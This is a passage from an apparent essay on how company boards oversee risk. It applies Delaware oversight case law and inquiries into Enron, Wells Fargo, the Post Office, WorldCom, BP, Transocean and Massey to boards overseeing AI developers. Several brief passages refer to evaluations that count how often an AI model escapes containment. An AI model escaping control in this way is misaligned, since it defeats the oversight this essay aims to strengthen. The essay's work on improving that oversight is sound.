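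In July 2015 all the directors signed a prospectus that gave a response rate of 60%, and Clovis raised more than $316 million. Managers had received the final figure of 42% a week earlier. In November, after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had insisted on confirmed responses, Clovis announced that the rate was as low as 28–34%. Its shares fell by 70% at once, and it later abandoned the drug.

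Unlike Blue Bell's board, Clovis's had a committee responsible for compliance with FDA rules, and its directors spent hours discussing the trial. Slights therefore doubted that the shareholders could prove there was no reporting system. But he let the case proceed on the second part of the test, because the complaint supported an inference that the directors had seen red flags and consciously ignored them.

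Several directors had run or financed drug companies, and one was a Harvard professor who had led clinical trials, so Slights thought it reasonable to infer that they understood the difference between confirmed and unconfirmed responses. He also refused, "at least at this stage", to let them rely on section 141(e). If the allegations were true, the board's slides and the pressure from Tagrisso made it unreasonable to trust what managers said about the response rate.

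The directors argued that the FDA had accepted unconfirmed responses as interim results because Roci was on an accelerated path to approval, and Slights said that they might yet prove it. He also doubted whether the shareholders could show that poor oversight had caused the losses, since Roci may not have worked. A separate insider trading claim failed, partly because the directors who had sold shares kept at least 96% of their holdings, which suggests they did not know that the price was about to collapse.

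The SEC's case against Clovis and two of its executives ended in penalties of about $20 million, and investors received $142 million in another suit. Both cases settled without establishing what the outside directors had understood.

AI evaluations give managers similar choices about how to count. If the model's true escape rate is 8%, as in the earlier example, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one escape in ten attempts is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. Suppose the company's safety framework sets its threshold by the ten-attempt figure, but the board's slide shows 8%, with "single attempt" in small print. A director with a background in machine learning should probably notice the mismatch. If *Clovis* applied, a court might infer that such a director did notice, and be less willing to accept that the board had relied on management.

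This gives experts some reason to avoid safety committees, which is unfortunate because they are most likely to spot the problem. But the legal risk is easy to exaggerate, because Clovis had agreed to follow a well-known standard under FDA supervision, and AI testing has no standard as settled. Without a clear rule about which measure to use, shareholders would struggle to show that directors knew a figure was wrong.

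### How courts test independence

The outcome of *Marchand* also depended on whether one director, W.J. Rankin, could fairly decide whether the company should sue Kruse. Kruse's father had hired Rankin as an administrative assistant in 1981 and later made him chief financial officer. The Kruse family had also led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building after Rankin. Rankin retired in 2014, so by the time of the lawsuit in 2017 his old job might no longer have disqualified him under the New York Stock Exchange's three-year rule.

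The Court of Chancery considered Rankin independent, partly because he had once voted to take the chairmanship away from Kruse. The Supreme Court held that Rankin's debt of gratitude to the Kruse family was enough to raise a reasonable doubt about his independence. It added that suing a person is a much bigger step than voting against him on a question of governance.

Delaware judges consider friendship and loyalty as well as jobs and money when deciding whether a director is independent. Earlier rulings had treated a fifty-year friendship or joint ownership of an aeroplane as a sign that a director might not be impartial, but occasional dinners together were not enough. The test also depends on the decision the director has to make. Refusing a colleague's request is easier than suing him, so a director found too close to a colleague to decide whether to sue him might still be able to vote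 against releasing a model.

### The 2025 amendments

Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) notes that other states have been trying to attract Delaware companies by arguing that Delaware is not friendly enough to directors. In March 2025 Delaware amended its corporation statute in directors' favour.

Under one change, if the board of a listed company has determined that a director meets the stock exchange's independence tests, courts must presume that the director is disinterested in any transaction to which he or she is not a party. A shareholder can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship. The change gives more weight to the exchange's tests, which largely ignore friendship. It does not help directors of private developers, and it is unclear whether it applies to the question in *Marchand*,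 which concerned a decision to sue rather than a transaction.

The other change may matter more for safety reports. Before suing, shareholders usually ask to inspect the company's records, and the complaint in *Clovis* drew on about 3,000 pages of them. The amended statute limits most requests to a list of formal documents, including board and committee minutes and materials that directors received in connection with actions they took. The list generally leaves out emails and managers' internal reports, although a court can order more in exceptional cases.

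A shareholder of an AI developer could therefore still see that a safety committee had approved a release, and probably the papers the committee had at the time. A briefing that led to no decision might fall outside the list. Test logs and messages that never reached the committee almost certainly would, and a shareholder would need them to prove that managers had withheld information. Some of the evidence against Blue Bell's managers came from government inspections, but AI developers face no comparable routine inspections.

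The Boeing ruling of August 2026 probably says little about these limits, since that suit dates from 2024 and the shareholders had, according to Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, already obtained voluminous records. (All three are partners at the firm that defended Boeing.)

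## Inquiries into companies whose committees missed misconduct

People who investigate a company after a scandal can ask what else the directors could have done, which a court deciding on damages cannot. They often get managers' emails, auditors' private notes and long interviews with the directors. But whoever commissions the investigation may have a stake in who gets the blame.

At Enron, Wells Fargo and Britain's Post Office, directors had some warning of misconduct and did too little about it. At WorldCom, the audit committee acted within two weeks of hearing about an accounting fraud. All four cases ended in scandal, so they cannot show how often committees succeed, but they show what happened to particular warnings.

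### Enron: expert directors who had heard a lot

Enron, an energy trading company, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt on 2 December 2001. Five weeks earlier, its board had set up a special committee to examine deals between Enron and partnerships run by its finance chief, Andrew Fastow. The committee's *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) concluded that the board had failed in its oversight duties.

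William Powers and Raymond Troubh joined Enron's board only after the scandal broke. Herbert Winokur had been a director since 1985 and had chaired the finance committee that approved some of the deals, so he took no part in the passages about the board. Powers, who ran the University of Texas law school, took no part in the passages about Vinson & Elkins, Enron's law firm, because the firm was a major donor to the school. The committee could not compel anyone to talk. Fastow refused to answer most questions, and Arthur Andersen, the outside auditor, did not let the committee interview its staff.

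The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) came out five months later. The senators had subpoenas and more than a million pages of documents, and their staff interviewed 13 past and present directors for three to eight hours each. Both groups had some interest in what they found. Powers and Troubh wrote for a company that was in serious legal trouble and might prefer to blame individual managers. The senators wrote while Congress was working on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and a finding that the board had been negligent would strengthen the case for passing it.

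Enron's audit committee had six members in 2001. Its chairman, Robert Jaedicke, was a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school, and another member, John Wakeham, was a chartered accountant. The Senate subcommittee thought only one of the six had limited familiarity with complex accounting. Agrawal and Chadha's results on financial expertise would have suggested a strong committee.

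In February 1999 Andersen gave the committee a one-page summary that rated the risks of Enron's accounting as high, medium or low. Each of the four issues on it had at least one "high" rating. On his own copy, which the directors did not receive, the lead partner, David Duncan, had written that many of the practices "push limits" and that others might well disagree with them. A colleague's lawyer later wrote that Duncan had made the same point aloud, but Jaedicke did not remember it. Jaedicke testified that Andersen's partners usually expressed comfort when the committee asked for their view, even with no managers in the room.

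Andersen gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001, and approved the accounts every year. The directors could reasonably have concluded either that the accounting was dangerous or that a leading firm had checked it and found it acceptable. Nobody asked for a second opinion or, it seems, asked what would happen to Enron's profits if another auditor disagreed.

### How Enron's controls worked in practice

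Fastow's partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, bought assets that Enron wanted to remove from its books. Enron's code of conduct did not allow employees to profit from a company that did business with Enron unless the chief executive waived the rule. Kenneth Lay, the chief executive, waived it for Fastow and asked the board to ratify his decision. The directors approved LJM1 in June 1999 in a one-hour telephone meeting that also covered a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. They had received the papers by fax three days earlier.

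Andersen's staff also had doubts. One of them asked Duncan in an email why any director "in his or her right mind" would approve such a scheme. Duncan agreed that it was a bad idea but said Andersen would insist on the board's approval before accepting it. When the finance committee considered LJM2 four months later, it counted Andersen's review among the safeguards, so Andersen and the directors were each relying partly on the other's approval.

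The board added controls as the partnerships grew. It required the chief accounting officer and the chief risk officer to approve every deal, and directors later heard that Jeffrey Skilling, the company's president, was approving them too. The audit committee was to review the deals every year and the finance committee every quarter. The compensation committee was to find out how much Fastow was making.

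Almost none of these controls worked. Skilling later testified that nobody had required him to approve the deals. The two officers checked procedure and narrow questions of risk, not whether the terms were fair to Enron. In at least 13 deals, the people who negotiated for Enron reported to Fastow, who was on the other side. At its first annual review, the audit committee got one sheet listing eight deals, each described in ten words or fewer. The Senate subcommittee found that the review lasted 15 to 30 minutes, while Powers and colleagues put such reviews at 10 to 15 minutes. No member asked for the approval forms, which were only a few pages long. The finance committee carried out one of its quarterly reviews and then stopped.

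Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the compensation committee, tried to check Fastow's outside income but let the matter drop when he got no answer. He had twice asked Enron's head of pay for the outside income of all the senior officers, without naming Fastow because he did not want to start gossip. A year later, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported on the partnerships, he and another director telephoned Fastow. Fastow told them that he had received $45 million, and LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in the margin of his notes.

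The finance committee also had a chance to question the Raptors, entities meant to protect Enron against losses on its investments. In a real hedge, an outsider agrees to pay if an investment loses value. The Raptors would have to pay mostly with Enron's own shares, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. If the investments and Enron's share price fell together, the Raptors would not have enough money to pay, and this happened within a year.

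The committee had enough information in May 2000 to see the problem. Notes of the meeting record that the structure "[d]oes not transfer economic risk", and a list of its risks began with "accounting scrutiny". Powers and Troubh thought the proposal should therefore have gone to the audit committee for a hard discussion with Andersen. The Raptors later accounted for more than 80% of the pre-tax profit Enron reported for the second half of 2000.

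### What Enron's directors did not hear

Managers and auditors did keep important facts from the committees. The table draws on both investigations.

| Subject | What directors heard | What they did not hear |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with LJM in 1999 | A list of eight | There had been ten |
| Returns on LJM2's investments | A projection of about 18%, in May 2000 | LJM2's own investors saw a projection of 51% that October |
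| The Raptors, February 2001 | One line in a list of deals | Two of the Raptors owed Enron about $175 million more than they could pay |
| Andersen's opinion, February 2001 | No material weaknesses | Senior partners had met a week earlier to discuss their concerns about LJM |
| An employee's letter, October 2001 | An anonymous complaint that needed no further investigation | Sherron Watkins had warned Lay that Enron might "implode" in accounting scandals |

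The directors relied on this in their defence. John Duncan, a director, testified that managers and auditors knew about the problems and "did not tell us". Winokur said that being a director is a part-time job and that nobody should criticise directors for failing to fix what others had concealed. He also told Congress that he disagreed with some conclusions of the investigation he had helped to run, according to HeraldNet's *Taking stock of Enron's board*. A lawyer for the board called the senators' findings "very unfair", according to Time's *Enron's Board Games*.

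Concealment explains why the directors did not know how much Fastow was making or that the Raptors were short of money, but not why they allowed a finance chief to negotiate against his own company or approved a hedge after hearing that it transferred no risk. Powers and Troubh similarly did not blame the board for failing to act on information that others withheld, but did blame it for not demanding more information and not probing what it had. The senators went further and found that the board had "knowingly allowed" high-risk accounting. That finding seems fair if it means that the directors knew the accounting was risky, but it does not show that they knew the accounts were false.

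Enron's directors were therefore misled about some things, but their main failure was that they did not act on what they knew. Some of them may also have been too close to the company to oversee it independently. The Senate subcommittee found financial ties between Enron and a majority of the outside directors. Enron paid Wakeham $72,000 for consulting in 2000 while he sat on the audit committee, and Enron and Lay had given nearly $600,000 in five years to a cancer centre that LeMaistre and another director had led. Directors also received about $350,000 a year in cash and shares, more than twice the average at large companies.

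It is hard to tell how much the ties mattered. Votes were nearly always unanimous, so directors without ties approved the same deals. Sarbanes-Oxley would now keep Wakeham off the audit committee because it bans consulting fees for the committee's members, but it would not have made anyone ask for the approval forms.

### Wells Fargo: a small number and a large one

In September 2016 federal regulators and Los Angeles officials announced $185 million in penalties against Wells Fargo, one of America's largest banks. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts without customers' permission. Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives* reports that the bank had fired about 5,300 people over five years for such practices, and that its directors said they learned that number only when the penalties became public.

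The board had a risk committee of independent directors. The *Los Angeles Times* wrote about the bank's sales culture in 2013, and early the next year managers told the committee that it was a notable risk. In May 2015, after the Los Angeles city attorney had sued the bank, the committee heard that 230 employees had been dismissed. That number may have been correct for some narrower group of employees, but it was only about 4% of the eventual total.

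The bank's independent directors blamed Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, for much of this. Canadian HR Reporter's *Wells Fargo board's report is too kind to itself* summarises their account, in which she disliked bad news, resisted attempts to take the problem higher and kept the number of dismissals from the board. The directors had an obvious interest in blaming her, so their account is weak evidence on its own, but in 2023 Tolstedt pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination. The case concerned a memo for that May 2015 meeting, which she knew would also go to the bank's regulator. Prosecutors said the memo left out how many employees had been dismissed or had resigned during investigations, and the fact that the bank looked into only a very small share of the employees whose activity had raised suspicion.

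The risk committee was therefore misled, but a follow-up question might have exposed the problem. The directors could have asked how many employees had been dismissed in each year and region, and how many suspicious cases nobody had investigated. They could have put the same questions to the personnel department or the bank's investigators without Tolstedt in the room. Even 230 dismissals for the same offence suggest that something about the job was causing the misconduct, not just that the bank had hired some dishonest people.

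The bank investigated very few of its staff over sales practices, and its dismissal rate measured only how many people it caught and punished. Managers were nonetheless reassured that these dismissals came to roughly 1% of branch staff a year, which the chief executive, John Stumpf, took as a sign that nearly everyone was behaving well. An AI developer could make the same mistake by reporting that only 1% of the conversations it reviewed were dangerous, if its filters selected hardly any of the dangerous ones for review.

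### Who investigated Wells Fargo's board

Wells Fargo's independent directors produced the bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) with help from the law firm Shearman & Sterling, which conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. A briefing paper for the California State Assembly names the four directors who oversaw the work as Stephen Sanger, the board's chair; Elizabeth Duke, its vice-chair; Donald James; and Enrique Hernandez, who chaired the risk committee. Hernandez therefore helped oversee an investigation into what his own committee had missed. In the Enron inquiry, by contrast, Winokur took no part in the passages about the board.

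The directors also used the findings to punish the people they blamed. Wells Fargo (2017) announced on the day of publication that it was taking back another $28 million from Stumpf and $47 million from Tolstedt. The findings included some criticism of the board, for instance that it should have centralised the bank's risk staff earlier. But Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that with minor exceptions the directors had ignored their own central role. Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, had already recommended voting against 12 of the 15 directors. Shareholders re-elected them all, some by narrow margins.

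The Federal Reserve, which supervises the bank's parent company, was harsher. In February 2018 it barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until the bank improved its governance and risk management, and it lifted this cap only in June 2025. The bank also agreed to replace four directors in 2018. The Fed sent a letter to Sanger, who had helped to lead the directors' investigation ten months earlier, calling his performance as the board's lead independent director an example of ineffective oversight. The Fed had no reason to protect the board, though it had some reason to emphasise the board's failures over those of the bank's supervisors.

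Tolstedt's guilty plea and the Fed's letters are consistent with each other. Managers gave the committee badly incomplete information, and the directors accepted vague reports on a problem they had known about since 2014.

### The Post Office: legal advice that stayed with the lawyers

The British government owns the Post Office, but self-employed sub-postmasters run most of its branches. From 1999 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu supplied. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster, and it often brought criminal charges itself instead of leaving that to the police and state prosecutors. But bugs in Horizon could create shortfalls when no money was missing. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved its data.

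Directors had some early warnings. Alice Perkins, who became chair in 2011, met a partner from the outside auditor that year, and her notes include a question about whether Horizon captured data accurately. In July 2013 Second Sight, a forensic accounting firm the Post Office had hired, reported that it had so far found no system-wide problem but two defects had affected 76 branches. The board discussed the report about a week later, and its minutes record concern that people might claim the Post Office had wrongly prosecuted them.

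The directors did not have much more serious evidence. The day before that meeting, Simon Clarke, a barrister at a firm that handled Post Office prosecutions, had finished a written opinion on the Post Office's main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer. Clarke concluded that the engineer had known about bugs in Horizon and had not disclosed them in his evidence, which put the Post Office in breach of its duties as a prosecutor. Perkins and Paula Vennells, the chief executive, later testified that they had not seen the opinion at the time.

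Susan Crichton, the Post Office's top lawyer, had come to present a paper to the board. She waited outside while Vennells presented it instead. We can't know what Crichton would have said, but the directors lost the chance to ask her whether the company still trusted its expert witness and whether the convictions were safe. In the following months, the board's audit and risk committee considered the company's policy on future prosecutions. A member could have asked then to read all the legal advice about the past ones.

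A similar thing happened under the next chair, Tim Parker. At a minister's request, he had Jonathan Swift, a senior barrister, review how the Post Office had dealt with the complaints. Swift finished in early 2016 and recommended more work, including on whether Fujitsu could change branch accounts remotely. Parker did not give the review to the rest of the board. He testified that Jane MacLeod, by then the Post Office's top lawyer, had advised him to limit who saw it to protect legal privilege, the rule that lets a company keep its lawyers' advice from opponents in court.

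A company's directors can normally read its legal advice without waiving privilege, but a company that expects lawsuits can easily cite privilege as a reason to withhold that advice from them. An AI developer that has just had a serious incident will probably ask lawyers to run the investigation, and its safety committee might then get only a summary.

The directors said in their defence that they had relied on what managers and lawyers told them, and Vennells said that she had been too trusting herself. The evidence from the hearings supports the outside directors on Clarke's opinion and Swift's review, which they never received. On this point they were uninformed rather than misled. But they knew in 2013 that Horizon had defects and that innocent people might have been convicted, and they did not insist on finding out whether this had happened. Ordinary board members were in a worse position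 to do so than the two chairs, who had heard more.

The government set up the public inquiry into Horizon even though it owns the Post Office and has had an official on the board. However, the inquiry's chair, the retired judge Wyn Williams, could compel witnesses and held the hearings in public. In the first volume of his findings, published in July 2025, he concluded that some senior employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office had maintained that the system's data was always accurate. He thought there was a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

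That volume dealt mainly with the harm to victims and their compensation, and Williams postponed the question of who was responsible. The account of what reached the board therefore rests on documents and testimony from the hearings. Some witnesses had reason to fear criminal charges, and most had reputations to protect.

### WorldCom: auditors who went to the committee

WorldCom was one of America's largest telephone companies, and its biggest expense was the fees it paid to use other companies' lines. In 2001 its finance chief, Scott Sullivan, told staff to start recording billions of dollars of these fees as investments. This spread the cost over many years and made the company look profitable.

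In the spring of 2002, the internal audit team, led by Cynthia Cooper, was checking capital spending and found large entries that nobody could properly explain. Sullivan asked her to delay the audit until later in the year. Cooper instead went to Max Bobbitt, who chaired the board's audit committee, and her team kept questioning the accounting staff. David Myers, the controller, admitted that he could not support the entries.

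The audit committee met on 20 June, heard Sullivan's explanation and gave him a few days to justify it in writing. He could not persuade the committee or KPMG, the new outside auditor. On 25 June WorldCom dismissed him and announced that it had wrongly recorded $3.8 billion of expenses. It went bankrupt in July.

The company then appointed three new directors, Dennis Beresford, Nicholas Katzenbach and C.B. Rogers, to investigate. None of them had been on the board during the fraud, so they had no conduct to defend. But they had some reason to blame people who had left, since WorldCom was trying to show a bankruptcy court and its customers that it had changed. In their 2003 findings, they criticised the old audit committee for meeting as little as three to five hours a year. They also traced false accounting back to 1999, so the committee had missed it for about three years.

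WorldCom's committee does not seem to have been more expert or diligent than Enron's. Enron's audit committee spent perhaps five to ten hours a year in meetings, if it met for an hour or two alongside each of the five regular board meetings. The two committees differed mostly in what information they received and who brought it to them.

A committee can ignore a "high" risk rating much more easily than $3.8 billion in expenses that the finance chief cannot justify. Enron's committee got a sheet of risk ratings from partners who said they were comfortable. Cooper brought specific entries, with amounts, and asked which accounting rule allowed them, a question that had an answer.

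Cooper's department answered to Sullivan in its daily work, but she could also bypass the managers involved and take a finding to the audit committee. At Enron, Watkins sent her letter to Lay, who had approved the arrangement with Fastow. Vinson & Elkins, which had advised on many of the deals, then looked into her concerns and presented them to the directors. The directors did not see the letter itself until Enron was collapsing. Employees exposed about a sixth of the frauds in Dyck, Morse and Zingales's sample, but few employees have both Cooper's authority to examine the books and her direct access to the directors.

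The outside auditors' positions also differed. KPMG had replaced Andersen at WorldCom only that spring and had no earlier approval to defend. At Enron, Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on the partnerships, so criticising them would have meant criticising its own work. WorldCom's longtime chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had also resigned in April, which probably made it easier for the board to act against his finance chief. One successful case is not enough to show which of these differences mattered most.

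An AI developer could copy some of them. It could give internal auditors access to the test logs and the right to call the safety committee's chair, and it could bring in evaluators who had not approved its earlier models. The accounting rule would be harder to copy. The tester from the earlier example could report the four escapes in 50 attempts directly to the committee. But unless the company's safety framework set a clear limit on escapes, managers could still argue that the number was acceptable, and the directors would need to know enough to disagree.

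## Inquiries into disasters and board safety committees

The fraud at WorldCom left false entries in the books, which an auditor could find. In a refinery, a coal mine or an aircraft factory, danger can build up for years while the figures that directors see are accurate and improving. Industrial disasters are a closer parallel to AI oversight than financial scandals are, because the danger is physical, technical and rare. The oil company BP had a board committee overseeing safety before one of its refineries exploded, and the coal company Massey Energy had one before an explosion killed 29 miners. Boeing had no such committee when two of its airliners crashed. It then set one up, and four years later a panel blew out of the side of another airliner in mid-air.

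### Falling injury rates at BP

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP set up and paid for an independent panel at the urging of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents. James Baker, a former secretary of state, chaired it. The other ten members included specialists in industrial accidents, a union safety official and Frank Bowman, a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear reactors. The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people, and its engineers reviewed how the refineries managed their equipment.

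The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel, distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means keeping dangerous substances and energy inside the pipes and tanks. Handrails and driving rules improve personal safety, but they do nothing about corroded pipes or untested relief valves.

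BP mostly used injury rates to judge both everyday safety and the risk of major accidents. The belief that small accidents predict large ones dates back at least to 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated that there were 29 minor injuries for every major one. But the prediction works only if small and large accidents have the same causes. Suppose a refinery halves its injuries from falls while poor maintenance doubles the yearly chance of an explosion from 2% to 4%. The chance of ten years without an explosion is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, so the board would probably see fewer injuries and no explosion for a decade.

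BP's board had an Environment and Ethics Assurance Committee, which received a safety report from managers every year. The Baker panel compared these reports with the refineries' own records.

| Year | What managers reported to the committee | What BP's other records showed |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Injuries that cost working time down 17%; three serious incidents at Grangemouth in Scotland | Measurement and review were the weakest parts of BP's compliance system, according to an outside consultant |
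| 2001 | Injury rates still improving; plant failure a "high risk issue" | 44 pressure safety valves overdue for testing at the Toledo refinery |
| 2002 | Injuries that cost working time down 20%; a plan to monitor leaks and overdue inspections | Leaks rising at Toledo and overdue inspections rising at Whiting, from 2002 to 2004 |
| 2003 | Injury frequency 16% better; major incidents down from 63 to 37 | 534 critical alarm components and 100 relief valves overdue for testing at Whiting |
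| 2004 | Injury frequency 6% better; no real progress on staff who ignored basic safety rules | 54 pressure safety valves overdue at Toledo |

The plan to monitor leaks and overdue inspections was good, but neither figure appeared in the committee's later reports. A director who had kept the previous year's report could have asked where they were. Managers also combined the figures as they passed them up. The reports that reached the head of BP's refining and marketing division no longer showed results for individual refineries, so the committee could not have seen that one of them was getting worse.

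The panel thought the fall in major incidents, from 63 to 37, meant little because such accidents are too infrequent to show a trend from one year to the next. That may be slightly too dismissive, since chance alone would rarely produce so large a fall if the incidents were independent. But the figures covered all of BP's businesses, and the panel also thought the refineries probably failed to report some incidents and near misses.

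The wrong measure therefore misled the committee. Apparently no one lied to it, since BP's executives seem to have trusted the injury rates too. Even the report for 2005 described performance as in line with past improvement, "excluding the Texas City incident". But the directors had heard three years in a row that parts of the company were not following its safety rules. Managers usually responded with a new standard or a stronger version of an old one. The committee could have asked how many sites complied with the existing standard before it accepted another.

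The company had better measures. For each refinery, the committee could have seen the number of leaks, the safety equipment overdue for inspection, and the age of unfixed problems that auditors had found. In mid-2005 the refining business had 2,378 open tasks to fix such problems, and almost a third were past their deadline. These figures would have shown that the risk was not falling along with the injury rate. Directors could not have used them to predict which refinery would explode, because Toledo and Whiting also had long backlogs but did not explode.

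The panel's criticism of the board was mild. It found that the directors had not ensured, "as a best practice", that managers ran an effective system for process safety. BP had told the panel not to assign blame. The panel never met the board, but it saw the committee's annual reports and parts of some minutes. These are good evidence of what directors were told, though they reveal little about what directors asked.

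BP did improve its injury rates, and the panel credited it for that. So attention from a company's leaders can improve results, at least on the things the company measures.

### From Texas City to the Deepwater Horizon

The Baker panel recommended that an independent monitor report to BP's board for at least five years. BP chose Duane Wilson, a refining engineer who had served on the panel. He reported to the board committee, by then renamed the Safety, Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee. He gave the directors a source of information outside management, but his job was to check progress at BP's American refineries.

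BP's next disaster happened in a different part of the company. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP had hired from Transocean, killing eleven people.

A few weeks before the Macondo explosion, BP published its annual report for 2009. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) examined the safety information that the annual report gave shareholders. The rate of recordable injuries had fallen from 0.43 to 0.34 in a year. Reported major incidents in refining were down 90% since 2005, but the annual report did not give the number of incidents. It also contained no leading indicators of process safety, which are figures that give warning before an accident, such as the number of overdue inspections.

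Tony Hayward, BP's chief executive, told shareholders that 47 of the company's 54 exploration and production sites, or 87%, had adopted a new management system for safety. But according to the Chemical Safety Board, BP had not effectively applied the system's safety practices at Macondo. The percentage measured how many sites had adopted the system, so it could be high despite a serious gap at the riskiest well.

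Progress at Texas City was also too slow. In September 2009, four years after the explosion, federal safety inspectors warned that the refinery had not finished identifying its critical alarms. BP later agreed to pay a $50.6 million penalty for failing to fix such problems. An outside monitor and a board committee were therefore not enough to get the problems fixed on time, even at a refinery under close scrutiny.

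The first inquiries into the Deepwater Horizon disaster contain little about BP's directors. BP's own investigation, published in September 2010, concentrated on the well, the rig and the decisions of the people working on them. The presidential commission that reported in January 2011 blamed weak regulation and bad management at BP and its contractors, but did not reconstruct what the board committee had known. The Chemical Safety Board examined corporate governance in more depth five years later, but much of its evidence on the board came from letters and reports to shareholders, which may leave out things that directors saw in private.

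Frank Bowman joined BP's board in November 2010. After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board had called for a director with expertise in process safety, and it repeated the advice for the whole offshore industry in *CSB Best Practice Guidance for Corporate Boards of Directors and Executives*. It had wanted the offshore regulator to issue this guidance, but the regulator declined because it did not think it had the legal authority.

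### What Transocean counted

Transocean's board had a Health, Safety and Environment Committee, which met once in 2010, the year the company's Deepwater Horizon rig was destroyed, while the audit committee met 17 times. Executives' bonuses were based 20% on safety, measured by a formula that counted injuries, the potential severity of incidents and dangerous objects that fell on deck. For 2010 the formula set the safety payout at 115% of its target, and the company described the year as its best ever for safety. The board's pay committee cut the payout to 67.4% because of the deaths on the rig. After a public outcry, the executives gave their safety bonuses to the victims' families.

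The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that seven months before the accident, Transocean's president, Steven Newman, had written to colleagues that their supposed leading indicators were only different ways of counting incidents. He suggested asking the rig managers how many jobs had gone ahead without a planning discussion. He expected them all to answer zero, and then he could ask how they knew.

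His question was more useful than most of the company's statistics. Transocean also counted the cards on which crews reported unsafe behaviour, but meetings on the rigs dealt with how many cards people had filled in rather than what they had written on them. Some workers told investigators that colleagues had lost their jobs because of the cards. A rising number of cards could therefore mean that crews were more alert, or that they were filling a quota with harmless remarks.

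For a drilling company, a more useful measure is the number of kicks and how long crews take to notice and control them. A kick is an unexpected flow of oil or gas into a well, and it becomes a blowout if it isn't controlled in time. In December 2009, oil and gas flowed up a well onto a Transocean rig in the North Sea. *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (Los Angeles Times, 2012) reports that federal investigators thought this incident "eerily foretold" the blowout on Transocean's Deepwater Horizon rig. A safety committee that reviewed every serious kick would have had the North Sea case to review four months before the Deepwater Horizon blowout.

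### Massey Energy's hazard records

On 5 April 2010, coal dust exploded in Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. The explosion killed 29 miners and injured two. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) called it the largest American coal mine disaster in 40 years.

Massey's board had a safety committee and was under a court order to oversee safety more closely. WYSO's *Unsealed Documents Reveal Lax Attention to Safety Before Mine Blast* (2011) summarises court papers on how this oversight worked. The order required a new vice-president for safety to report to the committee, but he reported to the chief executive, Don Blankenship. The committee started gathering information from the company's compliance system only after the explosion. The board took no action on several mines with well-known problems, including one whose injury rate was more than twice the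 national rate.

In public, Massey relied heavily on averages. It wrote to officials that its safety record had been better than the industry's in 17 of the past 19 years, according to Schmidt's *Massey takes on MSHA shortcomings in UBB letter*. But injuries are a poor guide to the risk of a coal dust explosion. These explosions usually begin when a pocket of methane ignites and throws dust from the floor into the air, where it burns. Mines prevent them by blowing fresh air through the tunnels, clearing away loose coal, spraying water on the cutting machines and covering the remaining dust with powdered limestone. A mine can neglect all of these precautions and still have no injuries from doing so before an explosion.

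Massey Energy also stated after the disaster that Upper Big Branch had averaged less than one violation per day of inspection since January 2009, in line with the national rate. This measure counts a minor lapse in paperwork the same as a serious buildup of coal dust. It can also make a dangerous mine look ordinary, because inspectors spend more days there, which lowers the average. Federal officials gave President Obama more useful figures that April. In 2009 they had ordered miners out of parts of Upper Big Branch 48 times for serious, repeated violations, and the mine's rate of such violations was nearly 19 times the national rate. Massey's directors could have asked for the number of these orders before the disaster, since the company had received them.

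Federal law requires mine examiners to record hazards in an official book that inspectors and miners can read. MSHA's investigators found that managers at Upper Big Branch also kept internal production and maintenance reports, which mentioned hazards missing from the official book. A 2011 report by the United Mine Workers of America has a chapter called "Two Sets of Books". In 2012 a former superintendent of the mine pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included falsifying the official records.

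An independent state investigation reached similar conclusions about the company. Occupational Health & Safety's *Massey Disputes Critical State Report* (2011) quotes the investigation's finding that Massey knowingly broke the law while "creating a public perception that its operations exceeded industry safety standards". Massey disagreed, arguing that a sudden inflow of natural gas had caused the explosion. Its critics had their own interests too. The union that represented miners in the investigation had long been in conflict with Massey, and MSHA had to explain why its own inspectors had not prevented the disaster. But the state investigators criticised the regulators as well as the company, and the guilty plea did not depend on whether Massey was right about the gas.

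A summary of the official hazard book would have misled the committee. To discover this, somebody had to compare the two sets of records for the same shifts and count the hazards that appeared in only one. The directors could also have asked for dust samples from the tunnels, which would have been much harder to falsify from an office.

Seventeen days after the explosion, Massey Energy announced that Blankenship, who also chaired the board, had its "full support and confidence". The board later asked a committee under Richard Gabrys, a director and retired accountant, to examine the company's safety record, according to the West Virginia Record's *Massey shareholders to get report on UBB explosion at meeting*. Blankenship retired at the end of the year, and in 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards.

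### Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor caused the flight control software to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

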